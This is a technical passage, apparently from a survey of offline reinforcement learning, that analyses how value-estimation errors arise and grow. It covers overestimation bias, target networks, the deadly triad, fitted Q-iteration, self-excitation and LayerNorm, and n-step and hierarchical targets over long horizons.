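The random rewards partly cancelled because their errors averaged zero. Such errors stop cancelling once an algorithm builds a target from the highest or lowest of several estimates. Suppose two actions are equally good, and their estimates have independent Gaussian errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The higher estimate equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them, and the lower equals the average minus half the gap. Che uses the identity for the lower estimate to explain why taking the lower of two critics' estimates penalizes uncertainty.

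The average of the two estimates is correct in expectation, and each estimate lies half the gap away from it. The difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of √2 σ, and its expected absolute value is √(2/π) times that, or 1.13σ. Taking the maximum therefore adds half of this, 0.56σ, on average, and taking the minimum subtracts the same amount.

If every backup adds new errors of this kind, 0.56σ replaces ε, and the bias accumulates to 0.56σ/(1 − 0.99), or about 56σ. With the same errors but no maximum or minimum, the estimate would be correct on average, with a standard deviation of about 7σ.

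The size of this bias depends on where the noisy estimates come from. If one action's true value is 2σ higher than the other's, a maximum rarely picks the wrong action, and the bias falls to 0.05σ. A gap like this can't reduce the bias of a minimum over two critics, because both critics estimate the same value. The minimum's bias shrinks when the critics' errors are correlated, to about 0.18σ per backup at a correlation of 0.9.

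An actor trained to raise Q has much the same effect as a maximum over actions. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved under some simplifying assumptions that such an actor also leads to overestimated values. They then trained DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an online actor-critic algorithm, on Hopper and Walker2d, and periodically compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were clearly too high. Their data were not corrupted, so ordinary approximation error was enough to cause the overestimation.

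The older remedy is double Q-learning. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it, the algorithm keeps two Q-functions and uses one to choose the best next action and the other to evaluate it. If the first overestimates an action by chance, the second is no more likely than usual to overestimate it too. Deep Q-networks (DQN), which apply Q-learning with a neural network, compute the target from a copy called the target network. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that this alone does not stop errors from accumulating, since an overestimate in the target network still enters the target. Double DQN chooses the action with the current network and evaluates it with the target network, which greatly reduces the accumulation in practice.

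Double DQN's remedy for overestimation did not help much in the actor-critic setting. In their 2018 experiments, Fujimoto and colleagues found that the policy changed so slowly that the current and target networks remained too similar to give independent value estimates. They instead trained two critics and used the lower estimate in the target, a technique called clipped double Q-learning. They accepted that this might make the estimates too low, but argued that underestimates do less harm because the policy avoids undervalued actions, so the error does not spread through the policy's updates.

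That argument applies only if a policy can choose a different action, and IQL's value learning has no such policy. If a state has only one recorded action, the lower of IQL's two Q-values becomes V, and any underestimate passes into the target for the step before. When a state has many recorded actions with independent errors, the expectile raises V, but only by about 0.3σ at τ = 0.7, so the downward bias from taking the minimum is larger. With heavy-tailed targets σ may be large, so this bias could plausibly have contributed to the collapsing value estimates that Yang and colleagues saw on Hopper.

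### What a slow target network changes

The rounds in these examples are complete: every entry receives its new value before the next round starts. A neural network takes many gradient steps to do the same, and the target network slows the process further. Suppose that the critic fits its targets immediately, with a new error of ε, and treat the copy's values, like its weights, as moving a share α of the way towards the critic's after each step. If the copy's error is e, the critic's error is γe + ε, and the copy's next error is

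(1 − α)e + α(γe + ε) = (1 − α(1 − γ))e + αε

The error settles at e = ε/(1 − γ), the same level as before. The slow copy changes only how long this takes. The error covers about 63% of the distance in 1/(α(1 − γ)) steps, which is 100 steps if the copy is refreshed completely each time (α = 1) and 20,000 steps at the benchmark's α of 0.005. At that rate, the error would have reached 99% of its final level by 92,000 steps, and the benchmark's training runs lasted 3 million. A collapse that began after a million steps would therefore be hard to explain by this kind of accumulation alone. Either the critic would have to lag far behind its targets, or something else, such as the policy or the size of the new errors, would have to keep changing.

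The slow copy is a running average of recent critics, so noise that varies independently from one gradient step to the next largely averages out before it can accumulate. At α = 0.005, the standard deviation of this noise shrinks by a factor of about 20, and any bias from taking a maximum or minimum over noisy values shrinks in proportion. But a false record produces the same error at every step, so averaging does not reduce it.

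Fujimoto and colleagues also tested the effect of the copy's speed in 2018, by tracking the estimated value of a randomly chosen state on Hopper with α at 1, 0.1 and 0.01. While the policy stayed fixed, the fully refreshed copy made the estimates more volatile, but all three settings converged in a similar way, which agrees with the calculation above. When the policy was learning from the critic, the faster copies made the estimates diverge wildly. They concluded that the actor and critic caused this failure together, because a poor policy makes the critic overestimate and the inaccurate critic makes the policy worse. They therefore updated the policy and the target networks only once for every two updates of the critic. Removing this delay from their final algorithm cut its average return on Hopper from 3,305 to 2,407, but slightly raised its scores on HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

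## When the error grows instead of levelling off

In a table of values, new errors of up to ε per round add up to at most ε/(1 − γ). This bound depends on being able to set each entry to its own target without changing the others. Neural networks and other function approximators share weights across states, so fitting the target at one state shifts the estimates at others, and a round of backups can leave the largest error bigger than before. If every round multiplies the error by a factor above 1, the error grows without limit, which is called error amplification.

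*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an example with two states. State 1 always leads to state 2, which leads back to itself. γ is 0.99, and all rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. The model has a single weight θ and estimates the two values as θ and 2θ. Both estimates would be exactly right if θ were 0. But if θ starts at 1, the target for each state is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, and no θ gives both states that value. With one record from each state, the least-squares compromise is θ = 1.188. Each further round multiplies θ by 1.188, so after 20 rounds it is about 31.

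Whether the error grows or shrinks depends on the mix of data. A process left to run spends almost all its time in state 2, and with records from state 2 alone, each round multiplies θ by 0.99, so the error shrinks toward zero. Adding correct records from state 1 raises this factor, which passes 1 once they make up about 4% of the data.

### The deadly triad

*Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gave the classic example showing that Q-learning with a linear model can diverge. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) describes a version with seven states and two actions. One action always leads to state 7, the other leads to one of the remaining six at random, and every reward is zero. The model has 14 linearly independent features for the 14 state-action pairs, so it can represent any table of values, including the correct one, but its weights still go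 to infinity. Q-learning takes small gradient steps towards its targets, and these steps may not approach the targets even when the model can represent them.

Baird's remedy was to minimize the squared TD error directly. This guarantees convergence, but to a different solution (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that bootstrapping with a linear model converges if the updates follow a single endless run of the process whose values the model is estimating. Sutton and Barto later gave the name "deadly triad" to the dangerous combination of function approximation, bootstrapping, and off-policy learning (training on data from a different policy than the one under evaluation). According to the economics survey, any two of the three are safe together. TD-Gammon,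 a successful backgammon program, combined the first two but learned from games played by its own current policy.

Combining all three makes divergence possible but not certain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) points out that DQN combined them and still learned to play many Atari games. Offline methods that bootstrap and try to improve on their data also combine all three, so the practical question is how readily their errors grow.

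### A formula for the error after T rounds

Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, studied a simpler task than learning a policy. They fixed a policy π and estimated its value from offline data, which removes the actor and any maximum over actions. Their model was linear:

Q(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ

Here φ(s, a) is a fixed list of d numbers, the features, and θ is a list of d weights. Fitted Q-iteration (FQI) starts with all weights at zero. In each round it computes the target for every record from the current weights, then finds new weights by least squares, with a penalty λ on large weights. Wang and colleagues note that DQN with a slowly updated target network works much like FQI with a neural network as the model.

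Suppose that some weights θ* give the true values exactly. Their Lemma 4.1 then gives the error in the weights after T rounds. In slightly rearranged form, it is

θ_T − θ* = b + (γL)b + (γL)²b + … + (γL)ᵀ⁻¹b − (γL)ᵀθ*

with

b = Λ⁻¹(Φᵀζ/N − λθ*), L = Λ⁻¹ΦᵀΦ′/N, and Λ = ΦᵀΦ/N + λI

The superscript T in Φᵀ marks a transposed matrix, while in (γL)ᵀ it is the number of rounds. The other symbols are:

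- N is the number of records, and I is the identity matrix.
- Φ has one row per record, containing the features of the recorded state and action.
- Φ′ has the features of the recorded next state, paired with the action that π would take there.
- Λ describes how widely the recorded features spread in each direction.
- ζ has one entry per record, the amount by which r + γV(s′), computed with true values, misses the true Q(s, a). If the records are correct, it averages zero.
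- b is the error that every round adds, from chance noise and from the penalty.
- L carries the old error into the next round. Φ′ turns an error in the weights into errors in the next states' values, and the remaining factors fit those errors to the recorded states.

Wang and colleagues print the last term with a plus sign, but it should be a minus, because the weights start at zero. The sign does not affect whether the error grows.

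With a single feature, γL is just a number. In the two-state example it is 1.188 with equal data from both states and 0.99 with data from state 2 alone. Suppose that the weights start out correct and each round adds an error of 0.1:

| Rounds | Error at γL = 0.95 | Error at γL = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| 50 | 1.85 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 31 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 257 |

If each round multiplies the error by 0.95 and then adds 0.1, the error approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2. With a factor of 1.02 it grows without limit, although the two cases are still hard to tell apart after ten rounds. With many features, γL is a matrix, and its eigenvalues are the factors by which it multiplies errors in different directions. If even one eigenvalue has magnitude greater than 1, the error grows without limit, even if the errors in all the other directions settle.

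The error can also grow without noise. The last term, (γL)ᵀθ*, comes from starting at zero instead of at the true weights. This initial error fades if γL shrinks errors, and otherwise it grows like any other. Wang and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation without randomness in the rewards or transitions. They drew 100 random features for each recorded pair and another 100, independently, for its successor. They then set the rewards so that a linear model was exactly right. With 100 records, the error grew exponentially over 100 rounds. With 200, it still grew exponentially but much more slowly. The result with 200 records is better evidence, because 100 records are barely enough to determine 100 weights.

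### Two conditions that prevent growth

That a model can represent the true values is not enough, as both the simulation and the two-state example demonstrate. The stronger condition is Bellman completeness, the requirement that the model can represent all its own targets. In a linear model, for every choice of weights θ, there must be weights θ′ such that, for every state and action,

φ(s, a) · θ′ = E[r + γ φ(s′, π(s′)) · θ]

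The two-state model fails this test because it can't assign 1.98 to both states. When completeness holds and the data are plentiful and well spread, FQI fits each round's targets almost perfectly, so the largest error shrinks as it does in a table. Wang and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy then grows only polynomially with the number of features and the horizon 1/(1 − γ). A table always satisfies completeness, but nobody can tell whether a neural network does on a real task by inspecting the dataset.

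The other condition restricts the data instead of the model. In every direction, the spread of the next-state features must be less than 1/γ² times the spread of the recorded features. At γ = 0.99, the ratio must be below about 1.02. Data from π itself have a ratio of 1 once its distribution of states has settled, so data from any other source can exceed that ratio by only about 2%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so errors may not grow even when it is violated.

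### More correct data, worse estimates

Wang and colleagues then tested features that a successful agent had learned. They used six standard tasks: MountainCar and CartPole, which have a few discrete actions, and the simulated robots Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. For each task, they trained an agent online, using DQN for the first two and TD3 (Fujimoto et al., 2018) for the robots. They took the agent's final policy as the policy to evaluate and the last hidden layer of its value network as the features. These features should be able to represent the policy's values, at least approximately.

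They collected 1 million samples with this policy and added either 0.5, 1 or 2 million samples from random behavior, or 1 million from one of four weaker policies. They ran each experiment five times and compared the estimates with true values at 100 states. They also picked the best of five penalty strengths in hindsight, which an offline learner could not do.

On Walker2d, FQI's error rose as they added random data. They plotted that result without listing the values, but they did list them for least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), a related method. Its root-mean-square errors on the four robots were:

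| Dataset | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million samples from the policy | 44.0 | 24.9 | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| + 0.5 million random | 48.1 | 27.5 | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| + 1 million random | 57.9 | 30.1 | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| + 2 million random | 72.8 | 36.7 | 16.9 | 67.8 |

The true values on Walker2d averaged 336.6, so the error there rose from about 4% to 20% of the average true value. The dataset still contained all the original good samples. In ordinary regression with an adequate model, adding 2 million correct examples should not increase the error this much.

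LSTD does not iterate, so its errors can't have built up over rounds. It solves directly for the weights FQI would settle on, by inverting a matrix that is equivalent to I − γL when the penalty is negligible. When γL has an eigenvalue close to 1, that matrix is close to singular, and small errors in the data cause large errors in the weights. The LSTD figures therefore show sensitivity to the mix of data, and the evidence for growth over rounds must come from FQI.

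That evidence is strongest for the weaker policies. FQI's error exceeded 1,000 in nine of the 24 combinations of task and weaker policy, and in some of them the curve rose exponentially with the number of rounds. The error was smaller than the true difference in value between the two policies in only five combinations, four of them on HalfCheetah. An offline learner would need roughly that accuracy to choose between the two policies. The error did not increase steadily as the added policy got weaker. On Walker2d, it was 121 with the best of the four, above 1,000 with the second, 43 with the third, and above 1,000 again with the worst.

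These experiments were in some ways easy for FQI, since at least a third of each dataset came from the policy being evaluated. But they used frozen features, whereas a critic in deep reinforcement learning keeps changing its features as it trains, which could lessen the problem or make it worse.

### How an update can raise its own target

*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu et al., 2023) analyzes Q-functions whose features do change. In the earlier example, the reward was 1, γ was 0.9, Q(s, a) was 6, the target was 10 and the TD error was 4. Suppose an update raises Q(s, a) to 7, but the network generalizes so strongly that V(s′) rises from 10 to 11.5. The new target is 1 + 0.9 × 11.5 = 11.35, so the TD error grows to 4.35. The next update is therefore larger and raises the target further. Yue and colleagues call this loop self-excitation.

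To measure generalization, they used the neural tangent kernel:

k(x, x′) = ∇Q(x) · ∇Q(x′)

Here x and x′ are state-action pairs, and ∇Q(x) lists how strongly each of the network's weights affects the estimate at x. When a small gradient step changes the estimate at x, the estimate at x′ changes in proportion to k(x, x′). In a single transition from x, x* is the next state paired with the policy's action there. The TD error for that transition grows if γk(x*, x) is larger than k(x, x).

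For a whole dataset, one small step with learning rate η changes the list of TD errors, u, as follows:

u ← (I + ηA)u, where A = γG(X*, X) − G(X, X)

X contains all the recorded pairs, X* contains the next states paired with their highest-Q actions, and each G is a table of kernel values. The TD errors grow if the largest eigenvalue of A, called the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure (SEEM), is positive. The matrix I + ηA plays the same role as γL in FQI, but acts on TD errors instead of errors in the weights. If the policy's actions make X* nearly the same as X, A is close to −(1 − γ)G(X, X), which shrinks errors. The errors can grow only if the next pairs differ from the recorded pairs but their Q-values still respond strongly to updates at the recorded pairs.

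The prediction assumes that the policy's preferred actions and the relative sizes of the kernel values eventually stop changing. Yue and colleagues observed this in all their D4RL locomotion and AntMaze tasks but could not explain it. When the values diverged, the preferred actions moved to the edge of the allowed range, far from the recorded actions. The estimates for recorded actions then kept rising toward the estimates for these extreme actions, which kept rising too.

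SEEM was tested on critics trained with different discount factors. Runs with a positive SEEM later produced Q-value estimates above 1 million, and the others did not. Within a run, SEEM and the Q-values surged at the same time. This is weak evidence that either caused the other, because the network's weights determine both.

A more demanding test used a toy task in which an agent moves around a plane and every reward is zero. For a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent, the theory predicts that 1/|u| falls linearly, so the estimates should reach infinity at a definite step. Yue and colleagues fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 and predicted a crash at step 605. When they continued training, the network's values became undefined at that step.

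### Growth under practical optimizers

Growth in that toy task is faster than exponential because larger weights also enlarge the kernel. In a linear model the kernel is constant, so growth is exponential. Most practitioners train nonlinear networks, usually with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight, so during steady divergence every weight changes by about the learning rate per step, however large the gradients are, and the weights grow linearly. Multiplying all the weights of a three-layer network by 10 multiplies its output by about 1,000, so its Q-values should grow with the cube of the time since the growth began, and on D4RL tasks they did. Such estimates grow without limit, but not by a fixed factor per round as in the scalar example.

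Yue and colleagues left the slow target network out of both their analysis and these measurements. In the scalar model, each step multiplies the target network's error by 1 + α(γL − 1), so a slow target network delays growth without stopping it. At Yang and colleagues' α of 0.005 and γL = 1.002, an error of 0.01 would take about 920,000 steps to reach 100. Amplification could therefore produce a collapse late in a run of 3 million steps, which is hard to explain by errors that only add up towards a limit. However, γL may vary in a real network, and nobody measured it in the corrupted-data benchmark.

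In practice the slow copy helps, but not always enough. Yue and colleagues tested DDPG without a slow target network on reduced versions of the D4RL datasets. They then added the slow target network, a second critic and layer normalization, in that order, and each addition improved the total score.

### Layer normalization

An ordinary network with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, becomes linear far from its data. An update near the data then changes the network's estimates more at points further away. In a two-layer example by Yue and colleagues, a change in the estimate at the point (0.1, 0.2) moved the estimate at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. Layer normalization (LayerNorm) limits this effect by subtracting the mean from a hidden layer's outputs for each input and dividing them by their spread, so multiplying all the outputs by ten makes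 no difference to the next layer. With LayerNorm, the change in the example was largest at the updated point and faded with distance.

They proved that as one point moves away from another, the kernel between them can grow in proportion to the distance without LayerNorm, but stays below a constant with it. This bound does not ensure that γk(x*, x) stays below k(x, x), and they describe the step from the bound to a lower SEEM as intuition, not proof.

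In experiments on a Walker2d dataset, LayerNorm kept both SEEM and the Q-values low. Normalizing the output layer's weights also helped, but weight decay and dropout, two common ways of limiting overfitting, did not. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit by its mean and spread over a batch of inputs, produced large oscillations. LayerNorm also stopped a linear model from diverging in Baird's example.

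In one AntMaze task, value divergence also affected the policy. Yue and colleagues trained Diffusion-QL, which combines Q-learning with imitation, on uncorrupted data at several imitation strengths. With weak imitation, the score rose to a decent level, then dropped to zero as the measured values diverged. With strong imitation, the score stayed at zero because the data rarely contained good routes. Weak imitation with LayerNorm gave stable values and a good score that lasted. Over six AntMaze tasks, Diffusion-QL averaged 29.6 without LayerNorm and 73.1 with it. The LayerNorm version averaged 80.8 when they also trained the policy more often on successful runs.

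LayerNorm helped when data was scarce but changed little with the complete datasets. Yue and colleagues drew individual transitions at random from nine D4RL locomotion datasets. With only 1% of the transitions, the values diverged in all the existing methods, which scored between about 50 and 150 points in total over the nine tasks. LayerNorm raised the total from 50 to 300 for CQL and from 70 to 228 for TD3+BC, an actor-critic method with an imitation term. Even 300 points is only about 33 per task, so stable values did not make up for the missing data.

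### Later work on the remedy

LayerNorm has since become the most common normalization in off-policy learning, according to *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025). *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) explains that LayerNorm is appealing because the norm of the weights then limits the Q-values, even for actions outside the data. This protection weakens if the weights grow, because the limit rises with them.

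Batch normalization may have failed partly because of how it was implemented. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) compared ways of applying it in the critic. Using the current batch's statistics at one particular training step badly biased the Q-values. Using stored statistics at that step led to stable convergence, though not in every environment when the replay buffer was small.

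Methods other than normalizing hidden layers can also interrupt the loop. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies several agents that learn together from fixed data, where the actor and critic can together amplify the scale of the values. Its method divides by the spread of the values in each batch, in a way that leaves the solution of the Bellman equation unchanged. Normalizing only the actor's side still allowed slow growth, but normalizing the critic's side as well kept the scale stable throughout training.

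*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026), the most recent evidence, tested LayerNorm in soft actor-critic, an online method, with many critic updates for each step of experience. In 32 paired runs on Walker2d, a warning rule for runaway values flagged 17 of the plain critics and none of those with LayerNorm. Yet in the pairs where neither run triggered the warning, the LayerNorm run ended with about a third of the plain run's return. The result comes from one robot in an online setting, but it is a good reason not to treat stable Q-values as a substitute for test scores.

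### From missing data to false data

Wang and colleagues varied the distribution of the data, and Yue and colleagues mainly varied its coverage and the design of the critic. Neither group corrupted any records, so their results establish that backups with function approximation can amplify errors when every record is true, but not that backups amplified errors in Yang and colleagues' corrupted runs.

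The formula does carry over, and in it the four kinds of corruption have different effects. A wrong reward changes only ζ, and through it the error b that each round adds, so it can't make a stable γL unstable while the features are fixed. A wrong next state changes L through Φ′, and a wrong state or action changes L through Φ. Take the two-state example with data from state 2 alone, where γL is 0.99. If 30% of the records falsely show a next state that the model values at 3θ, γL rises to 1.14 and the estimates diverge. If the false next state has a value of θ instead, γL falls to 0.84. If the false records are split evenly between the two, γL stays at 0.99. False next states can therefore cause amplification, prevent it or make no difference, depending on which states they are.

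This partly agrees with the benchmark, where random corruption of states and next states hurt EDAC's performance more than random rewards did. But wrong actions also change L, and EDAC performed well with those.

Yue and colleagues ran experiments with sparse data that offer a closer parallel. They point out that complete trajectories restrain divergence because each next state is also the starting state of another record, so training updates its value directly. Drawing transitions at random removes many of those links, and the benchmark removes them for 30% of the records by corrupting next states independently. The parallel is imperfect because a 1% sample removes nearly all the links, and its next states are real, unlike the corrupted ones.

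Computing SEEM at regular intervals during a corrupted run would test the connection directly. This would need little new theory for EDAC or CQL, but IQL would need a modified measure because its targets come from a separate V network instead of the highest Q-value. The equation for u also applies to negative errors, so a similar loop could in principle have driven IQL's estimates on Hopper to such large negative values.

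## Error accumulation over long horizons with clean data

Errors that add up without multiplying can still do serious damage if a task is long enough. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, using correct data that covered every state and action. They attribute much of offline reinforcement learning's trouble with difficult tasks to the horizon, the number of steps needed to reach the goal.

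### The combination lock

The test task is a chain of H states, with H between 256 and 4,096. Each state has two actions. The correct one moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the last state, where the episode ends. The discount factor is 1, so the true value of a state is minus the number of steps left, or −4,095 at the start of the longest chain.

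A random draw fixes the order of the states and the correct actions. The network's only input is a binary code for each state, and neighboring states on the chain need not have similar codes, so the network has to memorize the correct action for every state. Because the tested policy is deterministic, a single wrong action is enough to make it fail. The agent returns to the start, works its way back to the same state and repeats the mistake.

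Park and colleagues trained two versions of DQN on this task. One used the ordinary one-step target. The other used an n-step target, which adds up n recorded rewards before it relies on an estimate:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

With n = 64, each backup carries information about the goal back 64 states instead of one. This information reaches the start of the longest chain after 64 successive backups, compared with 4,095 when n = 1.

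Each version had a dataset that suited it. The one-step data was drawn evenly from all 2H state-action pairs. The 64-step data consisted of segments with random starting states. Half the segments contained 64 correct actions and half contained 64 wrong ones. One-step DQN did worse on the 64-step data than on its own, so its dataset did not put it at a disadvantage. Both versions used double Q-learning and layer normalization, and trained for 5 million gradient steps.

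As the chain got longer, the success rate of one-step DQN fell faster than that of 64-step DQN. The two had similar TD errors, but one-step DQN had much larger Q errors. Its Q errors also grew with distance from the goal, as expected if errors add up as they travel backwards. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks made little or no difference to one-step DQN's success rate or Q errors. 64-step DQN did much better, even with the default network.

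This result directly supports the "along the trajectory" part of Yang and colleagues' postulate, although it comes from a toy task with clean data. It is weaker evidence that errors grow "throughout the training process", because Park and colleagues measured the Q errors only at the end of training.

### How a small TD error can hide a large Q error

Suppose training leaves every estimate 0.1 above its target. The TD error is then 0.1 everywhere, and the squared loss is only 0.01. The estimate for the state just before the goal is 0.1 too high. The estimate for the state before that is 0.2 too high, because its target already contains the first error. After 4,095 one-step backups, the Q error is about 410. With 64-step targets it is about 6.4, although the TD error is still 0.1. If the errors had random signs instead, the Q error would typically be about 6.4 with one-step targets and 0.8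 with 64-step targets.

With γ = 1, backups pass earlier errors along without shrinking them, so the ε/(1 − γ) bound no longer applies and only the length of the chain limits the total error.

A second process produces the same pattern without any accumulated error. In a table that starts at zero and receives only exact backups, a state 4,000 steps from the goal has a value of −100 after 100 rounds. Its target is −101, so the TD error has a size of 1, while the Q error is 3,900 because correct values have not yet propagated from the goal to that state. Here, too, the Q error grows with distance from the goal.

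The slow target network adds to the delay in propagating values. At the experiment's update rate of 0.005, a change takes about 200 gradient steps to pass through the target network. A chain of 4,095 backups would therefore need roughly 820,000 steps even if the critic fitted its targets immediately, against about 13,000 with 64-step targets. Both fit within the 5 million training steps, but a real critic takes time to fit its targets, so some of the measured Q error may be due to delay. Measuring the error several times during training would help distinguish delay from accumulated errors. Error from delay shrinks with more training and leaves the values too high, while accumulated errors don't necessarily do either.

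The success rates are weaker evidence of accumulation than the Q errors for two further reasons. They are averages over all of training, so a method that learned late would score poorly even if it ended well. The 64-step data also make the choice between actions easier. In the first state of the longest chain, the true Q-values are −4,095 for the correct action and −4,096 for the wrong one, a difference of 1. In the 64-step data, 63 more wrong actions always follow a wrong first action, which lowers its target by another 63 and widens the gap to 64. By this arithmetic, the two versions have the same optimal Q-values only for the correct actions, although Park and colleagues describe them as having the same optimal Q-function.

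### A billion transitions

Park and colleagues then used four simulated robotics tasks based on OGBench, a collection of goal-reaching tasks for offline learning. In one, a robot arm rearranges eight cubes. In two others, it presses buttons to solve a "Lights Out" puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons. In the last, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze. For each task, they generated up to 1 billion transitions, about 1,000 times the usual amount, by scripting the robots to pursue random goals. They excluded image recognition and unfamiliar goals from the tests so that neither could explain a failure.

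The study tested IQL, SAC+BC (an actor-critic method with an imitation term), a contrastive method without TD learning, and behavior cloning. None solved all four tasks, and all scored zero on the cube task. More data often didn't help. On the 20-button puzzle, SAC+BC succeeded in 17% of test runs with 1 million transitions and in 16% with 1 billion. Nearly all of those successes came from one of the five test goals.

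Networks with up to 591 million parameters, about 35 times the default size, improved some scores but did not master the tasks either. Ten critics performed almost the same as two, and training for five times as long made a clear difference only in the maze. The standard methods generally improved with more data on the tasks with two cubes or 16 buttons, so the code and data collection were probably sound.

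Runaway values probably don't explain these failures, because all the networks used layer normalization and SAC+BC's critic could only output values between 0 and 1. Scores also mostly levelled off far below 100%, whereas in Yang and colleagues' experiments they rose and then collapsed.

Switching SAC+BC to n-step targets helped on three of the four tasks. They set n to 25 for the puzzles and 50 for the other tasks. With 100 million transitions, the success rates in percent were:

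| Task | SAC+BC | n-step SAC+BC | Hierarchical BC | SHARSA | Double SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 26 | 36 | 22 |
| 20-button puzzle | 19 | 71 | 6 | 96 | 94 |
| 24-button puzzle | 14 | 21 | 4 | 64 | 72 |
| Humanoid maze | 36 | 91 | 27 | 53 | 68 |

The first two columns are the cleanest comparison because the networks and training objectives were identical apart from the n-step targets, though Park and colleagues tuned the strength of imitation separately for each method. The benefit of n-step targets depended on having plenty of data. With 1 million transitions, n-step SAC+BC scored zero on both puzzles, while the one-step version scored 17% and 9%.

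SHARSA (state, high-level action, reward, state, high-level action), the paper's own method, shortens both the chain of backups and the policy's task. An imitation model proposes 32 subgoals, each a state the robot might reach n steps later. A critic trained with n-step targets picks the best subgoal, and a second imitation model chooses the actions to reach it. The critic estimates the value of the recorded behavior without maximizing over actions. Double SHARSA adds a second critic to choose among candidate actions on the way to the subgoal.

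Backups aren't the only source of difficulty in the cube task. Hierarchical behavior cloning has no critic, yet it reached 26% while n-step SAC+BC stayed at zero. A policy for a distant goal has to represent a complicated relation between states, goals and actions, and subgoals simplify that relation, so SHARSA's gains can't all come from fewer backups. SHARSA also didn't improve steadily with more data, since its score on the cube task fell from 36% to 21% as the dataset grew from 100 million to 1 billion transitions.

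Park and colleagues measured Q errors only on the lock task. For the robot tasks, the evidence that errors accumulate is indirect. A change that cuts the number of backups raised the scores, while many other changes had little effect.

### The price of a longer target

An n-step target replaces estimates with real rewards, but those rewards depend on what the data-collecting policy did after its first action. Any later mistakes lower the target for the first action.

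Suppose the agent in the lock is ten steps from the end of the longest chain, and the data contain a correct action, then a wrong one, then a correct one. The three steps cost 3 and leave the agent one state past the start, with 4,094 steps to go. The 3-step target for the first action is therefore −4,097, although the action's true value is −10. If the first action is wrong and the next two are correct, the target is −4,096, so the correct action looks worse than the wrong one.

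A one-step target avoids this because it uses the best action in the next state, whatever the data-collecting policy did there. With accurate estimates, it gives −1 − 9 = −10. Park and colleagues' 64-step data also avoid the problem because only correct actions follow a correct first action. In ordinary data, a critic averages over many continuations, so occasional mistakes matter less. But Park and colleagues acknowledge that n-step methods assume near-optimal behavior within short segments.

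### Can short segments hide the better policy?

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) argues that training on short segments can remove the information that separates a good policy from a bad one, and that no amount of data or model capacity can then recover it.

In the paper's simplest counterexample, an agent first chooses left or right. Both choices lead into the same corridor, where only one action is available at each step. At the end, the agent receives a reward of 1 if it went left and 0 if it went right. The learner sees only segments of H steps, which start after the choice and end before the reward. These segments are identical for both choices, so no learner that relies on them can tell which choice is better.

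The proof holds for that learner, but an n-step critic works differently. It trains on segments starting at every recorded state, including the one where the agent makes the choice, and adds an estimated value at the end of each segment. If the corridor states contain some information about the choice, backups can carry the reward to the first state for any n. If they contain none, a one-step learner also fails, because the next state looks the same after left and right, and the remedy is a target long enough to cover the whole episode. "Horizon reduction" is a confusing name for using longer targets, since they shorten the chain of backups by putting a longer stretch of real data into each target.

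In Nidadala and Guthi's second counterexample, each greedy action earns 1, but taking any greedy action leads to a large penalty after the segment ends. Four greedy actions followed by a penalty of 10 have a true return of −6, while a patient policy gets 0. A learner that maximizes only the rewards inside the segment prefers the greedy policy, because those rewards total 4 rather than 0. An n-step critic could still learn about the penalty through the value estimate at the end of the segment, provided the state records whether the agent has been greedy.

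The objection therefore applies mainly to methods that train on fixed segments with no value estimate of what follows. Nidadala and Guthi have a stronger case for their milder warning that good benchmark scores depend on properties of the task and data that nobody has checked. N-step methods do need such a property in the lock example, where the targets are misleading.

### Joining segments instead of stepping

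Choosing n for each task is awkward, and n-step targets reduce the number of backups only by a constant factor. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, proposed an alternative for tasks in which the aim is to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. If a state w lies on a shortest route from s to g, the distance from s to g is the distance from s to w plus the distance from w to g. With a value of γ to the power of the distance, adding distances means multiplying values:

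V(s, g) = V(s, w) · V(w, g)

Their method, TRL, learns values for long segments by combining the values of shorter ones. In the ideal case, each round doubles the distance covered, so 4,096 steps take 12 rounds. Searching all states for the best intermediate state w between a start s and a goal g would favor overestimated values, so TRL considers only states that lie between s and g on the same recorded trajectory, and replaces the maximum with an expectile.

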